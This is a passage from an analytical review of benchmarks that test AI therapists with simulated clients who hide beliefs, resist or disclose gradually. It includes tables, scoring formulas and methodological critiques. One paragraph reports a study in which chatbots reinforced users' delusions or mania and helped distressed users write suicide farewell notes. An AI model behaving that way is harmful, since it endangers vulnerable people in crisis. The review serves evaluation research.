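| PsychePass | 12, up to late 2025 | 12 competencies, by contest | Sessions that the therapist leads, and whether the winner is good enough | Not by name, and the script raises many subjects itself |
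| CareBench-CBT | 18 | CBT knowledge, reasoning about cases, and dialogue | Clients' recovery | Not in its main results |

When a benchmark scores exploration, the judge rates how the therapist explores, and none of the six awards points for what the therapist finds. This is a missed opportunity in MindEval, because the client's life story already describes their patterns of thought and the therapist never sees it. The benchmark could check how much of it the therapist uncovered. A few other benchmarks do something similar with beliefs that the client is told to hold back.

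The newest models with skill scores in the table are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), also from Sword Health, covers later models, reporting 40 simulated sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It sorts the therapist's turns into ten kinds of move, such as inquiry, interpretation and challenge, and by design does not score their quality. Inquiry was by far the most common move. Current models evidently ask plenty of questions without encouragement, so a benchmark that rewards asking will have trouble distinguishing models that explore a client's problems well from those that just keep asking questions.

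The largest recent test with simulated users measures how models respond to users in crisis rather than their counselling skill. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, published it on August 31, 2026. It covers 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But many would still help a distressed user write a farewell note or a story about suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) adds that a model may provide the note and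 urge the user to seek support in the same reply. Transluce reports each behaviour separately, so the advice to seek support doesn't offset the note, as it might in an average score.

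## Clients who hold back what they think

A benchmark can properly test how well a therapist draws out a client's thoughts only if the client starts the session holding some back. *Can You Share Your Story?* (Kim et al.) introduces MindVoyager, a benchmark that hides a simulated client's beliefs, reveals them when the therapist does well, and measures how much the therapist uncovers.

### Telling a model to be closed doesn't work

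To find out how ordinary simulated clients differ from real ones, Kim and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini play both therapist and client in 20 sessions. Three counselling experts then listed the differences. About 36% of their comments were about self-awareness, because the clients explained their feelings and habits too clearly. Another 26% were about how openly the clients shared experiences, 19% about how readily they accepted suggestions, and 11% about how fast their emotions changed. The experts said that real clients often can't answer a question because they are confused, have never thought about it or don't know where to start.

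The two most common complaints correspond to two client traits. *Openness* is willingness to share experiences and consider other views, so a client who hides what he knows lacks openness. *Metacognition* is awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings, which the man who missed his alarm lacks because he isn't aware of his core belief.

Instructing the model to be closed and unaware barely worked. Clients told to behave realistically averaged 5.0 out of 5 for both openness and metacognition, while those told to show little of either still averaged 4.28 and 4.15. GPT-4o-mini both played the clients and scored them, so these figures are rough, and a stronger model might follow the instruction better. However, the figures agree with the experts' comments. The cause is probably that the instructions contain the whole case, including the core belief, and a model that has just read "I am out of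 control" is likely to write something that reveals it.

### How MindVoyager hides and releases beliefs

MindVoyager therefore leaves the beliefs out of the instructions at first and adds them later. Each client is based on an expert-written diagram from the dataset behind Patient-Ψ, an earlier simulator for training therapists. Kim and colleagues divide the diagram into an outer and an inner part. The outer part describes up to three situations, each with the accompanying thoughts, emotions and behaviour. The inner part contains the client's relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies.

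The man with the missed alarm appears to be Alex, a client in the paper's sample conversations, since both have the same history and core belief. In another of his situations, Alex ignored an invitation to his cousin's wedding because he expected his mother to be ashamed of him. He copes by keeping his distance from his family. The model playing him starts with one situation in the hard setting and all three in the easy setting. In both settings, it starts without the inner part.

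During the session, a second copy of GPT-4o-mini acts as a "mediator" and decides what to release. It makes two kinds of check:

- Every four turns, it rates the client's openness and the rapport with the therapist from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more releases one further situation.
- At set intervals, it rates from 1 to 5 how well the therapist's questions help the client look inward. A rating of 4 or more releases the entire inner part.

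The mediator checks the questions after every turn in the easy setting. In the hard setting, it checks them every three turns according to one part of the paper and every two according to another. A session lasts at most 15 turns.

Kim and colleagues then calculate two scores. The first is the cognitive diagram exposure rate:

exposure rate = sessions in which the whole diagram is unmasked / all sessions

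A session counts only if every element is unmasked, so a therapist who earns everything except the third situation gets no credit for that session. The second is the induced diagram similarity score, which covers only the inner part. A language model reads the transcript and extracts what the client said about his history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs and coping strategies. The program compares each extracted element with the true one:

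similarity score = average of sim(true element, extracted element)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, each a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For embeddings *a* and *b*, sim(*a*, *b*) is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

The exposure rate records what information the client model is allowed to access, while the similarity score records what it then includes in its replies.

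### Six models in the hard setting

Kim and colleagues tested six models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. Camel is the small counselling model from the CACTUS project. The last column shows an LLM judge's score on six CTRS items, apparently as a percentage of the maximum. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | All situations unmasked | Inner part unmasked | Exposure rate | Similarity score | CTRS |
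|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% (1) | 20.9 (2) | 81.5 (5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.9% | 98.0% | 93.9% (2) | 22.4 (1) | 95.4 (1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 67.3% | 61.2% (3) | 14.7 (6) | 82.6 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8% | 65.3% | 57.1% (4) | 16.0 (5) | 86.6 (2) |
| Camel | 93.9% | 59.2% | 55.1% (5) | 17.8 (3) | 83.0 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 51.0% | 44.9% (6) | 17.2 (4) | 78.8 (6) |

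The two Llama models rank differently depending on the score used. The percentages correspond to 49 sessions per model. The 70B version unmasked the whole diagram in 48 of them, and the 8B version in 28. The 70B version also had the higher similarity score. But the judge gave the 8B version 86.6 on the CTRS items and the 70B version 81.5, so a developer choosing between them on the CTRS would pick the model whose clients revealed less.

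The client didn't always voice a belief once it was unmasked, and a therapist can only work with what the client says. In Llama 70B's sessions, the client had access to his core beliefs 48 times out of 49, but his core-belief score was only 26.5. Coping strategies scored lowest, between 2 and 10 for all six models. Kim and colleagues conclude that uncovering the diagram is relatively easy and that getting the client to elaborate on it is the hard part.

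The similarity scores look as if each session was counted as a match or a miss. GPT-4o's four component scores are exactly 9, 6, 6 and 1 out of 32, and cosine similarities would rarely give such simple fractions. The denominator also varies by model, from 32 for GPT-4o to 49 for Llama 70B, so some sessions seem to be missing from the averages. If the client revealed nothing worth extracting in those sessions, leaving them out inflates the weaker models' scores. Counting them as misses would lower GPT-4o's score from 17.2 to 11.2 and move it from fourth place to last.

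### Does the CTRS miss exploration?

Kim and colleagues report that the CTRS is slightly correlated with their two scores but not directly related to them, and conclude that existing methods can't adequately assess exploration. The ranks in the table allow a simple check. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For the CTRS and the exposure rate, the six differences are 4, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26. For the CTRS and the similarity score, the squared differences also happen to add up to 26, which gives 0.26 again.

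Six models are far too few to establish their conclusion, although the correlation of 0.26 seems to support it. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this high about a third of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement. Detecting a true correlation this small with reasonable reliability would take more than 100 models.

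The correlations also depend heavily on single models. Without Llama 70B, the correlation between the CTRS and the exposure rate rises to 0.70. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correlation with the similarity score falls to −0.30. The middle ranks are unstable too. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 8B and Camel unmasked everything in 30, 28 and 27 sessions, so a rerun could easily reorder them.

Kim and colleagues compare their scores only with the CTRS total. Comparing them with its two items on exploration as well would have been more precise. If the guided discovery item alone ranked the models in the same order as the exposure rate, the problem would be the averaging of the items, not the CTRS itself.

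### Pleasing the mediator

The exposure rate depends on how GPT-4o-mini rates the therapist's remarks. A rating of 4 requires "strategic and powerfully open-ended questions" that challenge assumptions or reveal hidden motivations, so a model that writes impressive questions may get this rating whether or not they suit the client. The best evidence for the mediator is that its ratings of therapists' remarks averaged 2.87 in high-quality human counselling sessions and 2.18 in low-quality ones. But even the good human counsellors averaged well below 4. They might still have passed, since a single high rating is enough to release the inner part, but it is odd that Llama 70B passed almost every time.

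Another weakness is that the rapport check grades the client more than the therapist. Its criteria include emotional vocabulary, voluntary elaboration and willingness to be vulnerable, all in the client's messages. GPT-4o-mini writes those messages and tends to make the client open whatever the therapist does. Under the instructions, ratings of 4 or 5 should occur in roughly 20% to 30% of typical sessions. In the hard setting, a therapist needs two such ratings from at most three checks to release every situation, and the six models did so in 80% to 100% of sessions.

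Some of the difference between easy and hard clients may come from the number of checks. Suppose a therapist has a 20% chance of passing each check on its questions. It would release the inner part in 96% of sessions with 15 checks and in 67% with five. GPT-4o-mini's actual figures were 94% and 67%. The other models fit this calculation less closely, but it shows that exposure can fall in the hard setting even if the client is no harder to question.

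The mediator also releases all of the inner part at once. A single question about the wedding, if the mediator rates it highly, gives Alex access to his rehab history, his core beliefs, his rules for living and his way of coping. A real therapist might learn about the drinking in the first session, notice a theme by the fourth, and put the belief into words in the eighth. MindVoyager stops after 15 turns, so a model that sensibly spent its first session on trust and the client's immediate troubles would score zero.

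Another finding supports the suspicion that the exposure rate rewards a certain style. Kim and colleagues classified every therapist message by technique and compared how much each model varied its techniques between kinds of client. GPT-4o, Camel and Llama 8B adapted most, and they have the three lowest exposure rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted least and has the second-highest. Perhaps its fixed approach was good, or the models that adapted more adapted badly. But if adapting to the client is a virtue, as Kim and colleagues believe, the exposure rate doesn't reward it.

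No real client took part in any of this. Three psychological experts compared MindVoyager's simulated clients with Patient-Ψ's and found MindVoyager's more human-like in 72% of easy cases and 92% of hard ones. This makes MindVoyager the better simulator of the two, but it doesn't show how closely its clients resemble real people. In the sample conversation with Alex at his most closed and least aware, he first says he doesn't know why he came, then later agrees that the therapist's plan "might be worth a try".

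*CCD-CBT* (2026) makes a more basic objection, calling systems that gradually reveal a ready-made diagram of the client's beliefs "omniscient" because a therapist never has one. Its own system reconstructs those beliefs as the session goes on. But a fixed answer is useful in a benchmark, since there is no other way to check what the therapist found.

### Releasing a fact only to the right question

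One response to these problems is to replace the mediator's general impression with narrower rules. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for smoking counselling in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. Their simulator, Evoke-Sim, has 83 clients based on real smokers who had talked to a counselling chatbot. It hides each client's reasons for quitting or continuing to smoke, and the next steps they might consider.

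A session has three stages. In the first, the counsellor must draw out at least one reason to quit smoking and one reason not to. In the second, the client's statements in favour of quitting must outnumber those against by at least three over the last ten turns. The client will discuss next steps only in the third stage, and the session succeeds if the client then commits to changing. The client reveals at most one new fact per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about that kind of fact. If the counsellor asks about three or more kinds at once, the client reveals nothing. If the counsellor persuades or confronts, the client refuses or argues for smoking. A counsellor who asks for a commitment too often too early loses the client.

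Language models still classify what the counsellor says, and fixed rules handle the other steps. The models answer questions such as "did the counsellor ask about barriers?" A person can check these answers more easily than a judgement about whether a question was powerful.

Zhu and colleagues compared three counsellors. The first was deliberately pushy and broke the principles of motivational interviewing. The second, MIBot, was the chatbot that the real smokers had used, and it followed those principles. The third, MI-Evoke, added advice on strategy at each turn. Each counsellor met all 83 clients twice, once with the clients simulated in the ordinary way, with the whole profile in view, and once under Evoke-Sim's rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, played every role.

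| Type of client | Counsellor | Client voiced both sides | Client committed to change | Quality of motivational interviewing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushy | 92% | 89% | 2.19 |
| Ordinary | MIBot | 95% | 94% | 4.70 |
| Ordinary | MI-Evoke | 100% | 100% | 4.44 |
| Evoke-Sim | Pushy | 49% | 0% | 1.05 |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 100% | 23% | 3.81 |
| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% | 4.37 |

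The strongest evidence against ordinary simulated clients is in the first row, where a pushy counsellor, designed to be bad at the job, got 89% of them to commit to change. A benchmark that counts such commitments, or the good mood that goes with them, will barely distinguish good counselling from bad. The judge did mark the pushy counsellor down for quality, but it rated MIBot above MI-Evoke with ordinary clients and below it with Evoke-Sim's clients.

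Evoke-Sim also shows where a counsellor goes wrong. MIBot uncovered 90% of the clients' reasons for smoking but only 32% of their reasons for quitting, so it mostly drew out the case against change. The judge rated MIBot higher than MI-Evoke for empathy (4.45 against 4.16), so ranking the two by empathy would have put the much less effective counsellor first.

MI-Evoke's near-perfect score means less than it appears to, because MI-Evoke received the same signals about the client's state that Evoke-Sim used to decide which information to release, and so had partial access to the test's rules. MIBot's 23% may be too low. Zhu and colleagues kept only profiles that contained a next step, so all 83 smokers had told the chatbot about a step they would consider. Under Evoke-Sim's rules, most of their simulated counterparts never reached the stage at which they could mention one, so real smokers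 seem to have been more forthcoming than the rules allow.

The rules also didn't stop the clients from making things up. In 47% of their turns, Evoke-Sim's clients introduced facts that weren't in view, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for the real smokers. Zhu and colleagues state that the benchmark's predictive validity still needs testing. The hidden facts are reasons that a smoker could give if asked, so Evoke-Sim tests whether a counsellor asks well and at the right time, but not whether a counsellor can help someone find a belief they were unaware of.

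### Making disclosure depend on trust

*PatientAct* criticises MindVoyager for using a single setting to control how open the client is. A real client may talk easily about sleep but avoid talking about childhood, and what they will discuss changes as trust grows. PatientAct therefore gives each memory its own threshold on a trust scale from 1 to 4. Thresholds are low for symptoms and high for formative memories. Trust starts at 2.5, and each exchange can raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5.

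Suppose Alex's difficulty getting up has a threshold of 2 and his memory of his mother's rejection has a threshold of 3.5. He can talk about his mornings from the start. He can share the memory only if the therapist raises the subject after at least four slightly helpful exchanges or two very helpful ones. A dismissive remark that subtracts 0.5 would undo two of the slight gains. If the therapist asks about his mother too early, the program signals to the client model that the subject is uncomfortable but withholds the memory. Alex might then go quiet, change the subject or push back, depending on how he usually copes.

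People with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations without knowing which simulator produced each one. They gave PatientAct 4.15 out of 5 for the pace of disclosure and 3.82 for the quality of its resistance. The best of three other simulators, which didn't include MindVoyager, scored 3.65 and 3.15. When the researchers put the whole profile into the instructions, PatientAct's rating for resistance fell to 2.78, which supports the idea that a model reveals whatever it can read.

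Many other designs from 2026 are similar. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the virtual patient reveals a hidden fact only if the clinician has met a condition specific to that fact and earned enough trust. In *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), the client's beliefs trigger resistance, which then changes during the session. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tests GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and other models with a resistant client, but it tells every model in advance to look for resistance and respond by, for example, slowing down. It therefore measures how a model handles resistance it expects, which is easier than noticing resistance unprompted.

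Trust as the condition for disclosure sounds like common sense, but the evidence from real therapy is thin. Chen and colleagues found no link between rapport in one session and disclosure in the next, though with a rough measure of rapport. They did find a small effect of empathic and exploratory remarks, and some of the same researchers used it to set the rules of a simulated patient in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026). Each therapist message adds to a running total:

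increase = 0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration)

Each reply scores from 0 to 2 on each quality, and the program adds a little random noise. The patient starts guarded, shares personal details once the running total reaches 4.5, and shares the most sensitive material at 10. A warm reply to the man with the missed alarm might score 1, 2 and 1 on the first three qualities and 0 for exploration, which adds 0.83 to the total. Including a specific question about what the morning meant to him would raise that to 2.03. A therapist who showed none of these qualities would need about 150 turns to reach 4.5.

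Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 conversations with two such characters. Disclosure rose as they showed more skill, almost entirely because of their exploratory questions. When the characters had ordinary instructions and no running total, disclosure stayed flat. The design suits training, where students need to see that good questions lead clients to disclose more. But it exaggerates how much therapists influence real clients. The therapist's skill determines nearly everything the simulated patient reveals, whereas therapists' remarks explained very little of the disclosure in Chen and colleagues' transcripts. The running total also never falls meaningfully, so a clumsy remark does not undo the therapist's progress.

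*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of rule with real conversations with companion chatbots, which offer company rather than therapy. Its simulated users have five "gates" that a chatbot must open in order, first by responding naturally, then by showing that it has understood a feeling, and so on up to deep trust. Judging or lecturing the user moves the chatbot back a gate. The order held up in 999 sessions with real users, in that people were more likely to share deep material after a gate had opened. But the gates didn't predict how deep a person eventually went. An apparent link between the two mostly disappeared when the judge model rated the user and the chatbot in separate calls.

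The same study shows that these rules affect how chatbots rank. Liu, He and colleagues trained versions of the simulator with and without details of which facts lay behind which gate. Leaving the details out moved some of the 12 chatbots by up to three places in the ranking, while a plain rerun moved them by no more than one. The chatbots' scores hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference. The study doesn't show which ranking is closer to the one real users would give.

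Like MindVoyager, PatientAct relies on a language model to decide after each exchange whether trust has gone up or down. This is a weakness because a language model's judgment can differ from people's. PatientAct found such a difference when it compared its full simulated client with a simpler version that skips the steps for working out the client's reaction before each reply. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred the simpler version on all five qualities, but human raters preferred the full one on all five. PatientAct hasn't yet tested whether its more realistic clients lead to a better ranking of LLM therapists.

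### Clients who don't know their own minds

Most of these designs treat a hidden belief as something the client has already put into words and can state once they open up. This fits a secret, but not the belief that Alex has never put into words.

In *Words Caught in the Heart*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Pandora around this difference. They argue that a case diagram is the clinician's explanation of a client, so a model that plays the client from one will give a clearer account of the client than the client could, even if the benchmark delays that account. In their example, a client who habitually devalues her achievements wouldn't describe this as a pattern. She might say that praise makes her uncomfortable and that the success doesn't really feel like hers.

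Pandora separates how willing the client is to talk from how well the client can put an experience into words. After each therapist message, it updates both and determines how the client currently sees the situation and what the client would blame for it, then what the client wants to get across. Finally, it plans the wording, using habits from the real or reconstructed client's speech, such as typical sentence length and how often they say "maybe". A client whose friend hasn't answered her message might say only that he may be upset with her or that she said something wrong.

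Xiao and colleagues tested Pandora against five other simulators, including their own version of MindVoyager, on 115 cases, 97 of them in Chinese. They measured how closely each simulator matched the original dialogue in when and in what order it revealed the client's story. Pandora scored 0.871 out of 1 and MindVoyager 0.634. The gap was widest on whether the client had mentioned the supporting experiences before the deeper ones that rest on them, where Pandora scored 0.875 and MindVoyager 0.378. MindVoyager's low score would be expected if all the inner beliefs unlock together, but the other four simulators scored about as low, so this can't be the whole explanation.

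Four raters also read individual client remarks and marked those that sounded like AI. They marked 7.2% of Pandora's, 54.4% of MindVoyager's and 4.4% of the originals. Without the step that plans the wording, Pandora's figure rose to 35.6%. The differences are large, but all four raters were co-authors, and Xiao and colleagues can't confirm that the raters never saw which system wrote each remark. Some of the original dialogues were themselves reconstructed or generated, so remarks that match them may still not match those of real clients.

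Xiao and colleagues leave open whether such clients would improve the evaluation of LLM therapists. MindVoyager's scores wouldn't transfer easily to them. Pandora's planning steps can use the whole case from the start, so there is nothing to unmask and no exposure rate to calculate. The similarity score would penalise a therapist whose client came close to the belief but never stated it, although a real client may get no further in one session. The therapist could instead write down the belief it inferred after the session, and a clinician could compare this account with the hidden case. Kim and colleagues' formula similarly defines the predicted diagram as the therapist's inference, but their program extracts the diagram from the transcript, so the score measures what the client said rather than what the therapist understood.

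## How far simulated clients resemble real ones

Most benchmarks still use simulated clients whose instructions contain the whole client profile. The experts who read MindVoyager's pilot sessions found such clients too self-aware, and several research teams have since measured how they differ from people. Because therapy transcripts are confidential, these teams compared the simulated clients with people in peer support chats, demonstration videos and acted sessions. A simulated client can differ from the people in these conversations without differing from clients in therapy.

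### How distress changes during a conversation

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues, ranging from chats between people to conversations that language models wrote in full. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave each client message one of 38 emotion labels. Each label corresponds to a level of distress, so the researchers could follow a client's distress turn by turn. On a sample of 705 messages, the distress scores from three language models correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. The models therefore rated distress similarly, but people might rate it differently.

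| Dialogues | Who produced the client's messages | Began negative | Ended positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People chatting with trained peer supporters | 95.2% | 67.3% |
| AnnoMI | Performers in demonstrations of motivational interviewing | 63.8% | 27.7% |
| PsyDial | GPT-4o, fitted around real counsellors' messages | 83.6% | 56.9% |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, writing both sides | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| PsychEval | GPT-5, writing both sides | 73.3% | 48.0% |
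| SimPsyDial | GPT-4, with a second copy as counsellor | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| PsyChain | Several cooperating models | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| New single-model set | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing both sides | 98.3% | 60.8% |
| New two-model set | GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, one on each side | 97.4% | 19.5% |

The main human reference is ESConv, a collection of support chats that Liu and colleagues built with crowdworkers in 2021. About 67% of its conversations ended positively, compared with 84% in SimPsyDial and 88% in PsyChain, which have generated clients. But in the researchers' own two-model set, fewer than 20% of conversations ended positively. The client's mood never changed between negative, neutral and positive in 44% of that set, compared with under 1% of the human chats.

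Much of this spread probably comes from the prompts. Near the end, SimPsyDial's counsellor had to ask the client to summarise what had improved, which invites a cheerful reply. In the two-model set, the client had to question suggestions and stay with painful feelings, and the counsellor had to avoid giving advice early on. CounselingEval's mood scores depended about as much on the client's scripted attitude as on the therapist.

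The share of human conversations that end positively also depends on the setting, so there is no single rate that a realistic simulator should match. Only 28% of the AnnoMI demonstrations ended positively, partly because people in motivational interviewing often talk about a habit they might change rather than acute distress, and many of their messages are neutral.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in pace between human and simulated patients. The study combined seven language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama and Qwen, with two published designs for simulating patients, and compared the resulting conversations with acted and crowdsourced ones about depression. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still going over their problems with little reflection. The simulated patients had mostly moved on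 by about the third turn, and their positive messages were increasing quickly by the fourth. Human patients averaged 18 words per message, while the simulators averaged between 64 and 319. At any turn, 30% to 50% of the human messages were emotionally neutral, but the simulators wrote hardly any neutral messages after the first turn.

Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating clients. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranked first, and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss ranked last. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware. Twenty mental health professionals compared excerpts from pairs of simulators, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time, but the pairs were all at least four places apart in that ranking.

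### Does the client react to the therapist?

If a client recovers on schedule whatever the therapist does, the recovery is no evidence of the therapist's skill. Gong and colleagues tested for this with *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the counsellor's move tells us about the client's next state once we know the client's current one. They sorted counsellors' messages into eight strategies, such as questions, suggestions and affirmations, and clients' states into low, medium and high distress. For a current state *c*, a move *m* and a next state *n*, the formula is

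I = Σ p(*c*, *m*, *n*) log₂ [p(*n* | *c*, *m*) / p(*n* | *c*)],

summed over all combinations. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the counsellor's move makes no difference to the odds of each next state.

Suppose a therapist is equally likely to offer a distressed client a question or a suggestion, and the client feels better afterwards half the time. If the client feels better after 62% of suggestions and 38% of questions, the therapist's choice gives about 0.04 bits of information about whether the client will feel better. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it gives only 0.007 bits.

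Any sample will show some link between counsellors' moves and clients' responses by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the counsellors' moves among exchanges that had the same client state and fell in the same fifth of the conversation. They then subtracted the average link in the shuffled data from the link in the original data. This also removes the false link that appears when both sides change their behaviour on their own as the conversation goes on, for example when counsellors tend to make suggestions late and clients tend to cheer up late.

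After this correction, the link between strategy and next state was 0.039 bits in ESConv, 0.007 in 100 dialogues that GPT-4o wrote with an ordinary prompt, and 0.013 in another 100 for which the prompt asked the two sides to respond to each other. Prompting worked better on the overall shape of a conversation. Clients began to recover 38% of the way through instead of 26%, closer to the human figure of 56%. Similar experiments with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed less than 15% of the gap in responsiveness for each model.

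The human figure is also small, since the maximum for three equally likely states is 1.58 bits. Real clients reacted only weakly, though still more than simulated ones, which barely reacted at all. The weak human reaction agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that therapists' remarks explained very little of what real clients disclosed next.

ESConv is also an imperfect standard for therapy. Its supporters were briefly trained peers, and about one in eight of their messages disclosed something about themselves, which professional counsellors generally avoid. The link between a counsellor's move and the change that follows might be stronger or weaker in professional sessions. The link may also be weak in the generated dialogues partly because of the counsellor, since two strategies made up 80% of the counsellor's messages in GPT-4o's dialogues, while no strategy exceeded 24% in ESConv.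 The measure can show that a counsellor's move predicts the change, but not that the move caused it.

In the prompting experiment, GPT-4o wrote both sides of each dialogue, whereas a benchmark uses separate models for therapist and client. Using separate models doesn't seem to help, though, because the link between the therapist's strategy and the client's next state largely disappeared in SimPsyDial and the new two-model set, which are the most like benchmark sessions. Gong and colleagues studied dialogues, not benchmark scores, so we can't tell from their work how much any ranking would change.

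*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* describes a similar case, in which disclosure by the simulated patients with ordinary instructions stayed flat. On a scale from 1 to 3, their disclosure started at 1.79 and stayed there in the half of the sessions where the human therapists showed more skill. In the other half, it fell from 1.67 to 1.55. These patients had every secret in their instructions from the start, which encouraged early disclosure. When the researchers told the model to begin guarded and open up gradually, then replayed the therapists' recorded messages, it still revealed sensitive material in 42% of its turns, compared with 15% for the version that had to wait for skilled questions.

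### Clients who are too much alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, compared GPT-4o's CACTUS sessions with RealCBT, a set of 76 CBT sessions from public video sites. They scored the words in each session for pleasantness, averaged the scores over a moving window of ten words, and correlated the curves between pairs of sessions. Human clients' curves were essentially unrelated to one another, with an average correlation of 0.015, while generated clients' curves had an average correlation of 0.215. The latter correlation is still weak, but it suggests that the generated clients partly follow a shared emotional script.

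The paper also concludes that real sessions vary more in emotion, but this is true mainly of the counsellors. The pleasantness of the generated clients' words tended to fluctuate slightly more than that of the human clients' words, though the difference was significant in only one of ten comparisons. Scoring single words is also a crude method, since it misses negations such as "not happy".

*The Average Patient* (2026) has stronger evidence that simulated clients are alike. It had 17 models fill in questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. Two people can both score 16 on the PHQ-9 even if one mainly sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything, and the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. Comparing patients with the same total shows whether simulated ones also differ in this way.

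Simulated clients mostly don't resemble real ones. At total scores from 15 to 24 on a depression questionnaire, simulated clients reported every symptom other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of questionnaires, whereas 47% to 62% of real respondents did. Across several questionnaires, simulated clients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than people with the same totals. They also overstated severity. When they were told that they had moderate depression, their median total was 17, which is in the next severity band up.

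Playing a role doesn't explain why the models so rarely answer "not at all" to questions about symptoms, because people who fake an illness give that answer more often. In one dataset, 39 students had pretended to be injured to get money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. No model's ratio exceeded 0.37.

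More detailed profiles helped only somewhat. With a one-line description, seven models produced a median of 16% of the variation found among real respondents. Adding a biography raised this to 23%, and the CACTUS intake forms gave 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which plays MindEval's clients, was among the 17 models in the main comparison. MindEval's four-paragraph life stories may produce more varied clients than a short biography, but nobody has tested them this way.

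When simulated patients are too alike, testing on them can fail to reveal a bad system. The researchers interviewed simulated patients and had a language model rate their symptoms from the transcripts. When each patient was privately given a real person's symptoms, this system correctly identified whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time, while a system that always reported every symptom would have scored 81%. When patients were given only a severity level, the scores could not distinguish the two systems, because those patients had nearly every symptom. Using real symptom profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variation missing among the simulated patients.

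This was a test of assessment, but counselling probably has the same problem. A therapist who assumes that every depressed client feels worthless will often be wrong about real people but rarely about simulated ones. Adding more clients like the existing ones to a benchmark will make the average score more precise, but it won't make it a better estimate of how the model would do with a varied group of patients.

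### Sessions without friction

Clients in therapy sometimes feel judged, misunderstood or pushed, and withdraw or argue. Therapists call this an *alliance rupture*. Chai, Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to look for ruptures in five earlier sets of generated dialogues (*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, 2026). The model detected them in 9 of 228 CACTUS sessions, 18 of 150 MAGneT sessions, and at most 6 of 228 in each of the other three sets. The researchers don't report a rate for human sessions, so a realistic rate is unknown, but it is unlikely to be this low in therapy with difficult clients.

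The simulator ALLY is designed to produce ruptures in the therapeutic alliance. Each client has a hidden state for the alliance and a list of therapist actions that hurt when done badly. One client, Marcus, is afraid that he will be asked to leave the cinema because he goes alone. When he hesitates and the counsellor keeps asking for the exact thought or sensation, he answers, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." If the counsellor acknowledges having pushed and asks how to make the questions easier, he takes part again.

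Twenty licensed therapists gave such ruptures an average realism rating of 3.72 out of 5. They saw only episodes that included a rupture and its repair, so the rating doesn't cover how often or when ruptures occur. ALLY's own counsellor noticed nearly 97% of the serious ruptures within two turns. Chai and colleagues warn that this rate won't carry over to real counselling, because their simulated clients show strain more clearly than real people do. They also describe the RealCBT videos as demonstrations, which may contain less conflict than everyday therapy. If so, comparisons with RealCBT make agreeable simulated clients look more realistic than they are.

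### What MindEval and CARE-Bench checked

MindEval compared its simulated clients with psychologists playing the same roles. Ten psychologists played 20 client profiles, talking to a chatbot for 25 minutes each time. Pombal and colleagues sampled 432 of the psychologists' messages and had GPT-5 Chat write the client's message at the same points, using either the full MindEval prompt or a one-sentence prompt. They then placed all the messages on a two-dimensional map, with messages similar in meaning and style closer together. Messages from the full prompt were 40.5 units from the human ones on average, compared with 63.6 units for the one-sentence prompt.

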